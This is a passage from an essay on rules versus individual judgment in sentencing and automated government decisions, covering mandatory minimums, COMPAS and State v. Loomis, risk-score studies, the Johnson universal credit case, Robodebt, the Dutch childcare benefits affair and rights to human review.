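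The share of cases involving between 280 and 290 grams rose from 0.5% before the change to 3.8% afterwards. It rose by 3.4 percentage points for Black and Hispanic defendants and by 1.4 points for white defendants, although in earlier years recorded amounts between 60 and 280 grams had followed almost the same pattern in each group. Tuttle found no sign that dealers or police had changed their behaviour, and traced the increase to 20 to 30% of prosecutors. The practice became less common but did not stop after the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that juries must decide the facts behind a mandatory minimum.

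Only 544 white defendants appear in the later data, so the exact size of the racial difference is uncertain. The new law also shortened sentences overall. Even so, some prosecutors seem to have applied the threshold unequally by choosing the number they measured against it, although the threshold itself was precise and public. The clerk who enters months of employment for the loan agency has the same kind of power. Software that calculated every box of the grid correctly would not prevent people from choosing the inputs this way.

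### A right to an individual sentence

Mandatory minimums limit a sentencing judge's discretion in the same way that the 24-month rule limits a loan officer's. American constitutional law forbids this kind of rule in death penalty cases, but rarely in others.

In 1972 the Supreme Court struck down the death penalty as states then ran it, largely because juries had no guidance on when to impose it. North Carolina responded by making the death sentence mandatory for first-degree murder. James Woodson had waited in a car as a lookout while two other men robbed a shop and one of them shot the cashier dead. Woodson said that one of the two, Luby Waxton, had hit him and threatened to kill him unless he came along. The law did not let a court consider this when sentencing him. The other man who had gone into the shop pleaded guilty to lesser charges and got a prison term.

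*Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976) struck down the state's mandatory death penalty law by five votes to four. The lead opinion objected that the law treated convicted people as "a faceless, undifferentiated mass". It added that juries had often avoided automatic death sentences by refusing to convict people they thought guilty, so a mandatory law could hide discretion without removing it. North Carolina had moved discretion to prosecutors and juries, much as the federal sentencing grid later moved power to prosecutors.

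The court has mostly limited this right to capital cases because it considers death different in kind from any prison term. In 1991 it upheld an automatic sentence of life without parole for a man with no earlier felony convictions who possessed 672 grams of cocaine. In 2012 it extended the right to offenders under 18 who face life without parole. The right does not cover an adult who faces ten years because of 280 grams.

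Two justices who often disagreed both came to think that the capital cases imposed requirements that conflicted. Scalia wrote in 1990 that states could not both guide juries towards consistent decisions and leave them free to show mercy for any reason, and said he would stop enforcing the second requirement. Harry Blackmun agreed in 1994 that consistency and individual fairness were in conflict, but concluded that the state should stop executing people.

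### Who gets a pre-sentence report?

England and Wales had a smaller version of this argument in 2025. A probation officer's pre-sentence report tells the court about an offender's life and what might have led to the crime. On 5 March the Sentencing Council, the independent body that writes guidelines for judges, published a new guideline on when courts should ask for one. Under the guideline, courts would normally need a report for offenders from certain groups, including ethnic, cultural and faith minorities, women and young adults.

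Critics from several parties called this "two-tier" justice, according to Dods Political Intelligence's *Sentencing Guidelines (Pre-sentence Reports) Bill Briefing*. The UK justice secretary, Shabana Mahmood, objected formally, and the *Sentencing Guidelines (Pre-sentence Reports) Act 2025* became law on 19 June. Under the Act, guidelines on pre-sentence reports may no longer single out groups by personal characteristics. Courts can still order a report in any case, according to Today's Family Lawyer's *Changes to sentencing guidelines prevent PSRs reference personal characteristics*.

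The guideline set out when courts should request a report on an offender, and would not have fixed anyone's sentence. Its defenders could say that a court which knows little about a minority offender's life is likely to guess. But a report can help keep someone out of prison, and a white man of 40 who grew up in care and has been to prison before would have had to rely on the court thinking to request one, unless he fell into some other listed group. The Council had tried to use a generalisation about groups to decide who received individual attention, which is what Binns feared agencies would do when they lack the resources to read every file.

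The Act ends that inequality without getting more people a pre-sentence report. One member of the House of Lords worried that courts would come to see the whole subject as political and ask for fewer reports (Westminster Brief, *Sentencing Guidelines (Pre-sentence Reports) Bill*). Working Chance, a charity that works with women who have convictions, similarly expects courts to know less about the people they sentence (*A step backward*, 2025). A rule requiring a report for everyone who might go to prison would have met both sides' stated aims, but it would have taken much more of probation officers' time.

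### COMPAS and *State v. Loomis*

Risk scores are much cheaper than reports. COMPAS, the American score at the centre of the dispute over error rates, predicts reoffending from a defendant's criminal file and an interview. In May 2016 journalists at ProPublica analysed the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. COMPAS's developer replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Chouldechova's identity shows why both claims could be true.

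Two months later the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided *State v. Loomis*. Police had linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part, but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not check the company's secret formula, that the score was based partly on his sex, and that it described groups although he had a right to an individual sentence.

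The court rejected all of his arguments. It held that the sentence was individual enough because the judge had other information and was free to disagree with the score. It also required every report containing a COMPAS score to warn judges about the tool's limits, and ruled that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Judges may still use the score to decide whether an offender would be safe to supervise in the community. These two uses are hard to distinguish, because an offender who is not safe to supervise in the community usually goes to prison.

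### When judges may overrule a score

*Loomis* depends on judges using their discretion well, and Virginia offers some evidence on whether they do. In the early 2000s, its courts began using risk scores for some felonies, partly to send more low-risk nonviolent offenders to alternatives such as probation. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders just on either side of the cutoff. Those who narrowly qualified for an alternative were six percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The scores therefore influenced judges, but judges still imprisoned more than half of the people recommended for alternatives.

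Stevenson and Doleac found no reliable evidence that the scores reduced reoffending, and judges seemed to use them less over time. One reason was age. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency and often continued to.

The scores' effect on racial disparities is harder to interpret. Across the state, they had no clear effect on the sentencing gap between Black and other defendants, but the gap grew in the courts that relied on them most. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more lenient with white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same high scores.

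Kentucky has used a points system at bail hearings since 1976. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the version that applied from 2011 to 2013. A defendant with another case pending got 7 points. An earlier failure to appear in court added 2, an earlier misdemeanour conviction 2 and having no steady means of support 1. The total of 12 counted as moderate risk. If he also had no verified address in an area where he had lived for a year, he got 2 more points and became high risk. A manager at the Bail Project, a charity, told The Intercept (2020) that its homeless clients do come back to court when someone helps them, but the form had no question about whether a defendant would have such help.

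Until June 2011, judges saw the risk level and decided for themselves how to use it. A new law then recommended releasing low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The scores stayed the same, so Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, could measure the recommendation's effect. It made judges about 50% more likely to release defendants without money bail. In a later draft, Albright (2025) lowers the estimate to 30–40% for borderline cases, after allowing for judges who had previously ignored the scores. Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation can share the blame if the defendant commits a crime.

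The recommendation raised the chance of release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Most of the difference arose because judges in areas with more Black defendants followed the recommendation less often. Megan Stevenson, one of the researchers on the Virginia study, told The Intercept that judges also tended to read "moderate" as low risk when the defendant was white and as a warning when the defendant was Black.

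Researchers in both states also worked out what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations. The Kentucky release figures come from Stevenson and Doleac (2018).

| Outcome | What happened | If judges had always complied |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky: rise in release before trial | 4 points | 37 points |
| Kentucky: white defendants' lead over Black defendants in release without money bail | 9.3 points | 3.3 points |
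| Virginia: rise in young offenders' chance of prison or jail, relative to older offenders | 4 points | 15 points |
| Virginia: rise in young offenders' sentence length, relative to older offenders | 12% | 53% |

In Kentucky, an automatic rule would have released far more people than the judges did, with a smaller racial gap. In Virginia, an automatic rule would have incarcerated many more young people, although Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that it would have reduced imprisonment overall.

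Whether a judge is wrong to override a risk score depends on what the judge is supposed to decide. Bail law generally limits judges to the risk that a defendant will flee or commit a crime, so a judge who overrules a good prediction and does worse has made a mistake. This seems to be common. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* summarises a study in which 90% of the judges who could overrule an algorithm did worse than it would have done alone. A sentencing judge also has to consider blame, and one who is lenient with a high-scoring 19-year-old may agree that he is likely to reoffend but think his age makes him less to blame.

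Judges have no such defence for treating Black and white defendants with the same score differently, unless they knew something relevant that the score left out. But removing scores might not help. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, by Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, found that detention before trial fell when a Texas county adopted a score, mainly because judges released more poor defendants. Violent reoffending did not rise, though other offences may have increased slightly.

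### Tools that disagree, and where courts use them now

Even a judge who always deferred to risk scores would have to decide which score to follow. In an Iowa case, *State v. Gordon*, the pre-sentence report gave the defendant's ratings on two tools for predicting sexual reoffending. He was high risk on SOTIPS, which has three categories, and average on Static-99R, which has five. *Forks Over Knives* (Greene, Shmueli and colleagues, 2020) uses the case to show how reasonable choices by designers can produce conflicting scores for the same person. Designers have to decide which records to use, how to define reoffending and where one category ends and the next begins.

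The two ratings in *Gordon* may be consistent. Static-99R relies mostly on a man's past, while SOTIPS includes attitudes and behaviour that treatment might change. "High" also covers more people when there are only three categories. But a judge with ten minutes to read the report will probably remember the word "high".

Greene and colleagues propose that developers record each choice they make, rerun the tool with the reasonable alternatives, and report how much a person's score changes. A defendant whose rating stays the same in 95 of 100 versions has weaker grounds for complaint than one who is rated high risk in 51.

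Courts and prisons still use these tools widely. In her 2025 draft, Albright cites a survey that found some kind of risk algorithm in every state's criminal justice system. More than 40 counties use the Public Safety Assessment, which adds up points for nine factors. *Judging Risk* describes a 2018 federal reform law that relies on risk scores to allocate places on prison programmes and help determine when prisoners leave. Immigration officers have also used such tools. Albright cites research showing that releases from immigration detention fell by half after the government removed release recommendations from its software, although the underlying risk scores changed at the same time.

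### Is predicted risk a fact about the person?

One of the warnings required under *Loomis* is that COMPAS identifies groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual. Loomis himself naturally concluded that a score is about other people.

An offender's risk score, unlike his earlier convictions, depends on whom he is compared with. Suppose that 100 men have records much like that of a 24-year-old burglar, and that 40 of them reoffend. His risk seems to be 40%. But 50 of the men are under 25, and 30 of those reoffend, compared with 10 of the older men. A tool that uses his age will therefore put his risk at 60%, and one that also uses whether he has a job might put it at 35%.

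On the other hand, most of the facts that go into the score are true of the burglar himself. Other people's records only show how much those facts tend to matter. A doctor who tells a smoker his chance of heart disease relies on data from other smokers, and the smoker would be foolish to reply that the estimate has nothing to do with him. By Schauer's argument, a judge who looks at the burglar and senses danger is also relying on other people's cases, and probably on fewer of them than the score does.

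A risk score may reveal little about an individual offender. Even under ideal conditions, Stevenson and Doleac's predictions explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. A tool would explain just under 3% if it divided offenders into two equal groups, of whom 32% and 48% reoffended. A probation service could use this difference to decide whom to supervise more closely. But if a court imprisoned everyone in the riskier group for public safety, 52% of them would be people who would not have reoffended.

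The purpose of the decision also matters. Bail depends on what the defendant is likely to do, so a court has to predict, and a tested score is better evidence than a hunch. Punishment is partly a response to what the offender has already done. Greene and colleagues contrast utilitarians, who would lock up likely reoffenders to prevent crime, with retributivists, who hold that people deserve punishment only for what they have done. For a retributivist, the burglar's age may reduce his blame, but it is wrong to add six months to his sentence because other young men went on to steal.

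Some retributivists might accept a compromise that lets a score shorten a deserved sentence but never lengthen it. Virginia's tool for nonviolent offenders was meant to work roughly like that, since its recommendations only diverted low-risk people from prison and jail. Yet judges locked up about as many nonviolent offenders as before. Sentences fell for people with low scores and rose for people with high ones, so judges seem to have treated the absence of a recommendation for leniency as a reason to be harsher.

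## What the rule of law requires of automated decisions

The Wisconsin court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because a judge, not COMPAS, had passed it. When a computer calculates a benefit payment, or the loan agency's software refuses the recovered patient, no official decides the case. If the result is still the one the law requires, it isn't obvious that the decision lacks anything the rule of law demands.

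### Conforming to a rule and being guided by it

The claim that automation serves the rule of law usually rests on Fuller's principle of congruence between announced rules and official decisions. Tasioulas replies that congruence requires more than decisions that match the rules. The decider must also be guided by the rules, reaching each decision because the rules require it.

Lex Machina, a program that predicts the results of American patent cases, reportedly does so more accurately than patent lawyers, using facts such as the names of the judge and the law firms. If a court adopted its predictions as judgments, many of them would be legally correct, but some parties would lose partly because of the firm they hired, which is irrelevant under patent law.

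In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) thinks this shouldn't matter, because "rule-following is as rule-following does". He imagines two artificial judges, Hal and Robby. Hal's programmers gave it the rules of law and instructions for applying them. Robby writes millions of possible opinions and picks one by comparing them with the precedents. If legal experts find Robby's opinions more faithful to the law, Volokh would appoint Robby.

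In Volokh's test, a program and, say, ten average judges write opinions on the same cases, and a panel of experts reads them without knowing who wrote which. The program passes if its opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the average judge's do. Volokh would also require the program to give written reasons for its decisions, which busy human judges often don't. The legal writer Richard Susskind, whom Tasioulas quotes, similarly calls it a fallacy to assume that machines can do people's work only by copying how people do it.

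There are good reasons to judge decisions by their results. If an official wrongly stops a disabled claimant's benefit, the official's sincere commitment to the law does little to help the claimant. And the reasons people give for their decisions are not always the real ones, as Volokh points out and the war-crimes experiment suggested.

But persuading the panel is a weak test of correctness, since the panel can only mark down the errors it notices. The way a system reaches its results is also evidence of how well it will handle untested cases. Tasioulas mentions a program that learned to tell pictures of wolves from huskies by looking for snow. It might have passed any test in which the wolves stood in snow. So even someone who cares only about outputs has a reason to ask whether the system reached them by applying the law.

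### Reasons and answerability

Tasioulas's further argument doesn't depend on error rates. He thinks the rule of law exists mainly to respect people's rational autonomy, their capacity to weigh reasons and act on them. People take published law into account when they decide what to do. When an official uses the same law to explain a decision, the people affected can check the decision, challenge it and see whether anyone considered their arguments.

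Systems that learn from data can fail to give adequate reasons for their decisions in several ways. The developer may keep the explanation secret, or nobody may have one. The explanation may be too technical for the person affected, or it may describe a correlation when the person needs a justification. The system may also write a good legal justification afterwards that played no part in the decision, which Tasioulas calls a "fool's gold" version of a reason. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, likewise argues that correlations between patterns in legal texts can't supply the rationale a valid judgment needs.

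None of this counts against the 24-month rule. "You have worked for eight months and our terms require 24" is easy to understand, cites the published rule and gives the true cause of the refusal. The objection about reasons therefore applies to learned scores and language models but not to the crudest kind of automation.

One objection to automated decisions is that no one answers for each decision the way a judge does. A judge decides to apply the law in a particular case and can be asked to defend that decision. The people who designed or bought an automated system answer for it in general, but none of them decided to refuse a particular patient. Tasioulas accepts that they are responsible but argues that their responsibility is more distant. He cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who would herself prefer an algorithm but found that offenders wanted a human judge even when told that a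 human might make more mistakes.

An obvious objection is that Tasioulas compares real software with ideal judges. He replies that human judging at least offers the possibility of being heard and answered, but this is little comfort to someone whose tribunal decides the case in two lines. Tasioulas doesn't claim that his reply settles the matter, and would weigh these values against speed, cost and accuracy for each kind of decision. For many decisions, these values must carry little weight. In the lecture *Information Law and Automated Governance*, the UK Supreme Court judge Sales (2023) doubts that an automatic parking fine offends anyone's dignity if the driver can challenge it and offer an excuse.

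### Refusing to listen

English courts worked out a compromise between rules and discretion long before governments used much software. An authority that has discretion under a statute may adopt a policy for using it, but it must not "fetter" the discretion by treating the policy as binding no matter what anyone argues.

The leading case is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971). British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each, and it applied for an investment grant. The ministry's policy was to pay nothing towards items costing less than £25. Lord Reid said that an authority with a great many applications could have a policy so precise that it amounted to a rule, provided it would still listen to anyone with something new to say. The ministry had listened to British Oxygen, so the company lost.

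The case therefore entitles applicants to be heard, but not to receive an exception. If a statute let the loan agency lend to "suitable" applicants, the patient could insist that somebody consider the year of treatment, and the agency could still refuse the loan. An agency could abuse this by reading every letter and never changing its mind. Its records would help expose the abuse, because an agency that has read 2,000 letters without making one exception probably isn't considering them seriously.

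Software that provides no way to raise a new point fetters discretion by design. In *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, a study of Canadian law, McCann (2023) argues that an algorithm can't exercise discretion, so an agency has to preserve it in the organisation around the algorithm. Automation does no harm where there is no discretion to preserve. Vancouver issues a dog licence to any owner who supplies the information and the fee, and a computer can do that well. But deciding whether a dog has a known tendency to attack without provocation takes judgment.

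Courts have also had to rule on whether a computer may make a decision. Sales describes a £100 penalty that a British tax computer issued for a late return. A tribunal held that the statute required an officer to decide, and Parliament later changed the law. In Australia, a court held that an automatically generated letter from the tax office wasn't a decision because it involved no mental process. An officer was therefore free to make a less generous decision afterwards, so requiring a human to decide doesn't always help the citizen.

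The rule against fettering protects only discretion that the law has granted, so it does not apply where the law itself fixes the result. If ministers had written the 24-month requirement into binding regulations, the agency would have no discretion to fetter, and the patient would have to challenge the regulations.

### Two paydays in one month

Danielle Johnson had to do exactly that. She worked as a dinner lady at a school, earned £472 a month and claimed universal credit, Britain's main benefit for people on low incomes. The Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020) explains how a computer calculated her benefit each month. In simplified form,

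award = maximum award − 63% × (pay received in the period − work allowance).

The work allowance is the amount a claimant can earn before the benefit starts to fall, and in 2018 hers was £192. Because she had applied on 31 August, each of her monthly periods ran from the last day of one month to the second-to-last day of the next. Her employer paid her on the last working day of the month. When the last day fell on a weekend, her employer paid her early, in a period that already contained the previous month's pay, and the next period contained no pay. With a maximum award of £950, the formula gives these results.

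| Pay packets in the period | Pay counted | Award |
|---|---|---|
| One | £472 | £773.60 |
| Two | £944 | £476.24 |
| None | £0 | £950.00 |

She receives £1,547.20 in benefit over two ordinary months, but only £1,426.24 when two pay packets fall in one month and none in the next. The £120.96 she loses is 63% of the work allowance she couldn't use in the month without pay. In 2018 this happened four times to anyone with her dates, a loss of about £484, close to her own estimate of £500 a year.

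The swings in payment also harmed claimants. Johnson went overdrawn and paid bank charges. Claire Woods, another claimant, wanted to become an occupational therapist and needed experience in the National Health Service, but the NHS pays on the last working day of the month. She took jobs at a livestock auction and a café instead, because their paydays would not cause these swings.

A lower court had ruled that the department was misreading its own regulations, and that pay should count towards the month in which people earned it. The Court of Appeal disagreed, which meant that the computer had applied the law correctly. The regulations deliberately counted money when people received it, so that a computer could apply them to millions of people, including those who live on commissions and lump sums.

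The judges nevertheless held that it was irrational, and so unlawful, for the minister to leave this problem unsolved. The government argued that a large scheme needs bright lines. It also said that changing the calculator would cost at least £7.35 million, or hundreds of millions by one official's estimate, and that correcting a single case by hand took an hour and a half. The Court of Appeal agreed that bright lines produce hard cases, such as a claimant just under 18. But this problem was predictable years ahead, affected many thousands of people and served no purpose of the scheme. The department had already amended the regulations many times without "fatally upsetting the computer". According to Leigh Day (2020), Johnson's solicitors, Lady Justice Rose wrote that the threshold for irrationality was "very high, but it is not insuperable".

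The mothers lost their case about pandemic grants largely because the government had acted in haste and had no record of their leave. The universal credit computer already held the dates of both payments, so an exception needed no new evidence or official's judgement.

Meers, in *Fatally upsetting the computer*, traces the problem to the design of the computer system, while the court traced it to the regulations. The two explanations are compatible, since ministers wrote the regulations to suit the computer system. Ministers amended the regulations later in 2020 so that the department could move one of the two payments to another month. Past claims took longer to resolve, and the Upper Tribunal (2023) was still considering the effect of the ruling when it ordered the department to decide one claimant's earlier entitlement again on a lawful basis.

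### Unlawful code and rigid rules

In Australia the software itself applied the law incorrectly. The Robodebt scheme looked for people who had been overpaid benefits, and Sales describes how it averaged income data held by the tax authority. Suppose a casual worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, and in the other half earns nothing and claims benefits. She is fully entitled to them because entitlement depends on income in each fortnight. But her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so Robodebt would treat her as having earned that amount in every fortnight she claimed, and send her a bill.

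The department treated everyone with the same records alike, but the law didn't allow it to prove debts this way. The government conceded this in a 2019 test case, and a class action and a Royal Commission followed. A system in Michigan may have been even less accurate. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) reports that it accused more than 40,000 people of owing money, and that 93% of the charges were wrong.

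A useful test is whether a careful official applying the law by hand would have reached the same result. The official would have done so in Johnson's case, so better programming alone couldn't have helped her, and someone had to change the law or hold it unlawful. The casual worker would have received a different result from a careful official. Giving officials a power to waive her debt would have been the wrong remedy, because she would have had to ask as a favour for money that was already hers.

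The test is harder to apply to a learned formula, which no official could work through by hand. Sometimes the result is absurd enough to show that the formula fails. Smuha (2024), in *From Rule of Law to Algorithmic Rule by Law*, describes an Idaho system that set care budgets for disabled adults. Recording an extra neurological impairment cut a person's budget by $8,095.

The Dutch childcare benefits affair combined a harsh rule with a discriminatory way of choosing whom to investigate. After a large fraud came to light in 2013, the tax authority began to check childcare allowances aggressively. Parents received the allowance in advance and had to pay part of the cost themselves. If a family received €9,000 towards childcare costing €10,000 but could prove it had paid only €600 of the remaining €1,000, the authority demanded the full €9,000 back, rather than an amount in proportion to the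 missing €400. Officials called this the "all or nothing" approach, and the authority applied it even to parents who had acted in good faith. Some families fell into such hardship that the state took their children into care.

Officials could have done all of this without a computer, as Smuha acknowledges, although automation let them do it to far more people. For years the Dutch courts accepted that the statute required full repayment, so a careful official would have reached the same result by hand. In 2019 the highest administrative court changed its interpretation and held that the authority could ask for less. A parliamentary inquiry later blamed judges as well as officials for applying the law more ruthlessly than its text required.

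The authority also used a risk model to pick applications for closer checks, and lacking Dutch nationality raised an applicant's risk score. Removing nationality from the model would have spared some families an investigation, but anyone caught would still have had to repay everything. With a more lenient repayment rule, the authority would still have investigated foreigners more often than Dutch citizens.

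### Rules by default, with a power to depart from them

Many lawyers favour a compromise between strict rules and case-by-case judgment, in which the rule decides ordinary cases and an official has real power to depart from it when it fits someone badly. The loan agency's terms might let staff waive the 24-month requirement "where a gap in employment was outside the applicant's control and does not make repayment less likely". Such a clause is close to Aristotle's equity, and it would help the recovered patient.

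*Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* argues that, in all but trivial or routine cases, people subject to such a power should get a chance to explain their case, a decision made by a human, reasons for that decision and an appeal. The US Supreme Court has required some chance to explain even for a school suspension of ten days or less. The chapter warns that governments might persuade people to sign these protections away. In its example, a disabled person gets an extra $20 a month for agreeing that a machine-learning program may end their benefit with no appeal. The chapter argues that courts should refuse to enforce such a bargain because a person in need isn't well placed to turn it down.

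Article 22 of the GDPR gives people part of this protection. It provides a right to human intervention in decisions based on a contract or consent, which helps a bank's customers. Public bodies usually have to rely on legislation instead. For decisions made on that basis, the article requires "suitable measures" to protect people but doesn't say that these must include human review. The refused patient may therefore have a clearer right to human review against a bank than against a public agency.

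Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the country's own version of Article 22. Organisations may now leave significant decisions to software in most cases, as long as they tell the people affected, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention. Stricter limits still apply to decisions based on sensitive data, including health records. Oddly, software that reads the patient's hospital records in order to approve the loan therefore faces stricter limits than software that refuses it by looking only at months of employment.

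Australian social security law treats a computer's decision as the department's own, and claimants can ask for an internal review and then go to a tribunal. The law also lets officials waive some debts in special circumstances. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the country's privacy law must disclose in their privacy policies if they use software for decisions that significantly affect people. This will make such systems easier to find, but it doesn't by itself entitle anyone to a human reviewer.

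An exception power need not cost much if most people never use it. Suppose the loan agency receives 50,000 applications and refuses 10,000, and a fifth of those refused ask for a review. At an hour and a half each and $40 an hour, the 2,000 reviews cost $120,000, or $2.40 per application received, compared with an extra $58 per application to judge every case under a standard. Sales suggests saving more by having the software first reconsider a disputed case using a longer form, and passing it to a person only if the applicant is still dissatisfied.

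### Whether human review works

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require. They defer to bad recommendations and overrule good ones, and their presence makes a faulty system look safer than it is. Green thinks agencies should have to prove that a system and its overseers work well together before adopting it. The record of judges who overrule risk scores supports his doubts about human oversight.

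Most of that evidence, though, concerns people who look at roughly what the algorithm looked at and try to improve on its prediction. Someone who reviews the patient's refusal instead has to decide whether a fact the software never had, like the details on Houston's court forms, is true and whether it matters. This gives some reason to expect more from reviews that bring in new facts than from a supervisor who only monitors scores, but an agency would still have to test it, for example by giving reviewers files with known errors and counting how many they find.

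Human review also does little about mistakes in the system itself. An official who checked a Robodebt bill by repeating the averaging would have confirmed it. Tribunal members set aside some of these debts years before the government abandoned the method, but their decisions helped only the people who had appealed. A department that loses such an appeal should have to look for everyone else in the same position.

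The people who ask for exceptions are unlikely to be the ones who most need them. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 refused applicants have a good case, and half of them are used to dealing with officials. If 60% of that half ask for a review and 15% of the other half do, 300 applicants will ask from the first group and 75 from the second. Even fair reviewers would then give four-fifths of the exceptions to the first group. The gap will be wider if reviewers also favour people they know or find sympathetic, and the exceptions made by American mortgage underwriters suggest this could happen.

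The agency can narrow this gap by asking everyone it refuses whether there was a reason for the break in their employment. It can also hide names from reviewers and have a second official decide a random sample of the same files. Some people shouldn't have to ask at all. If payroll records show that a woman was on maternity leave, the software can count those months before anybody refuses her.
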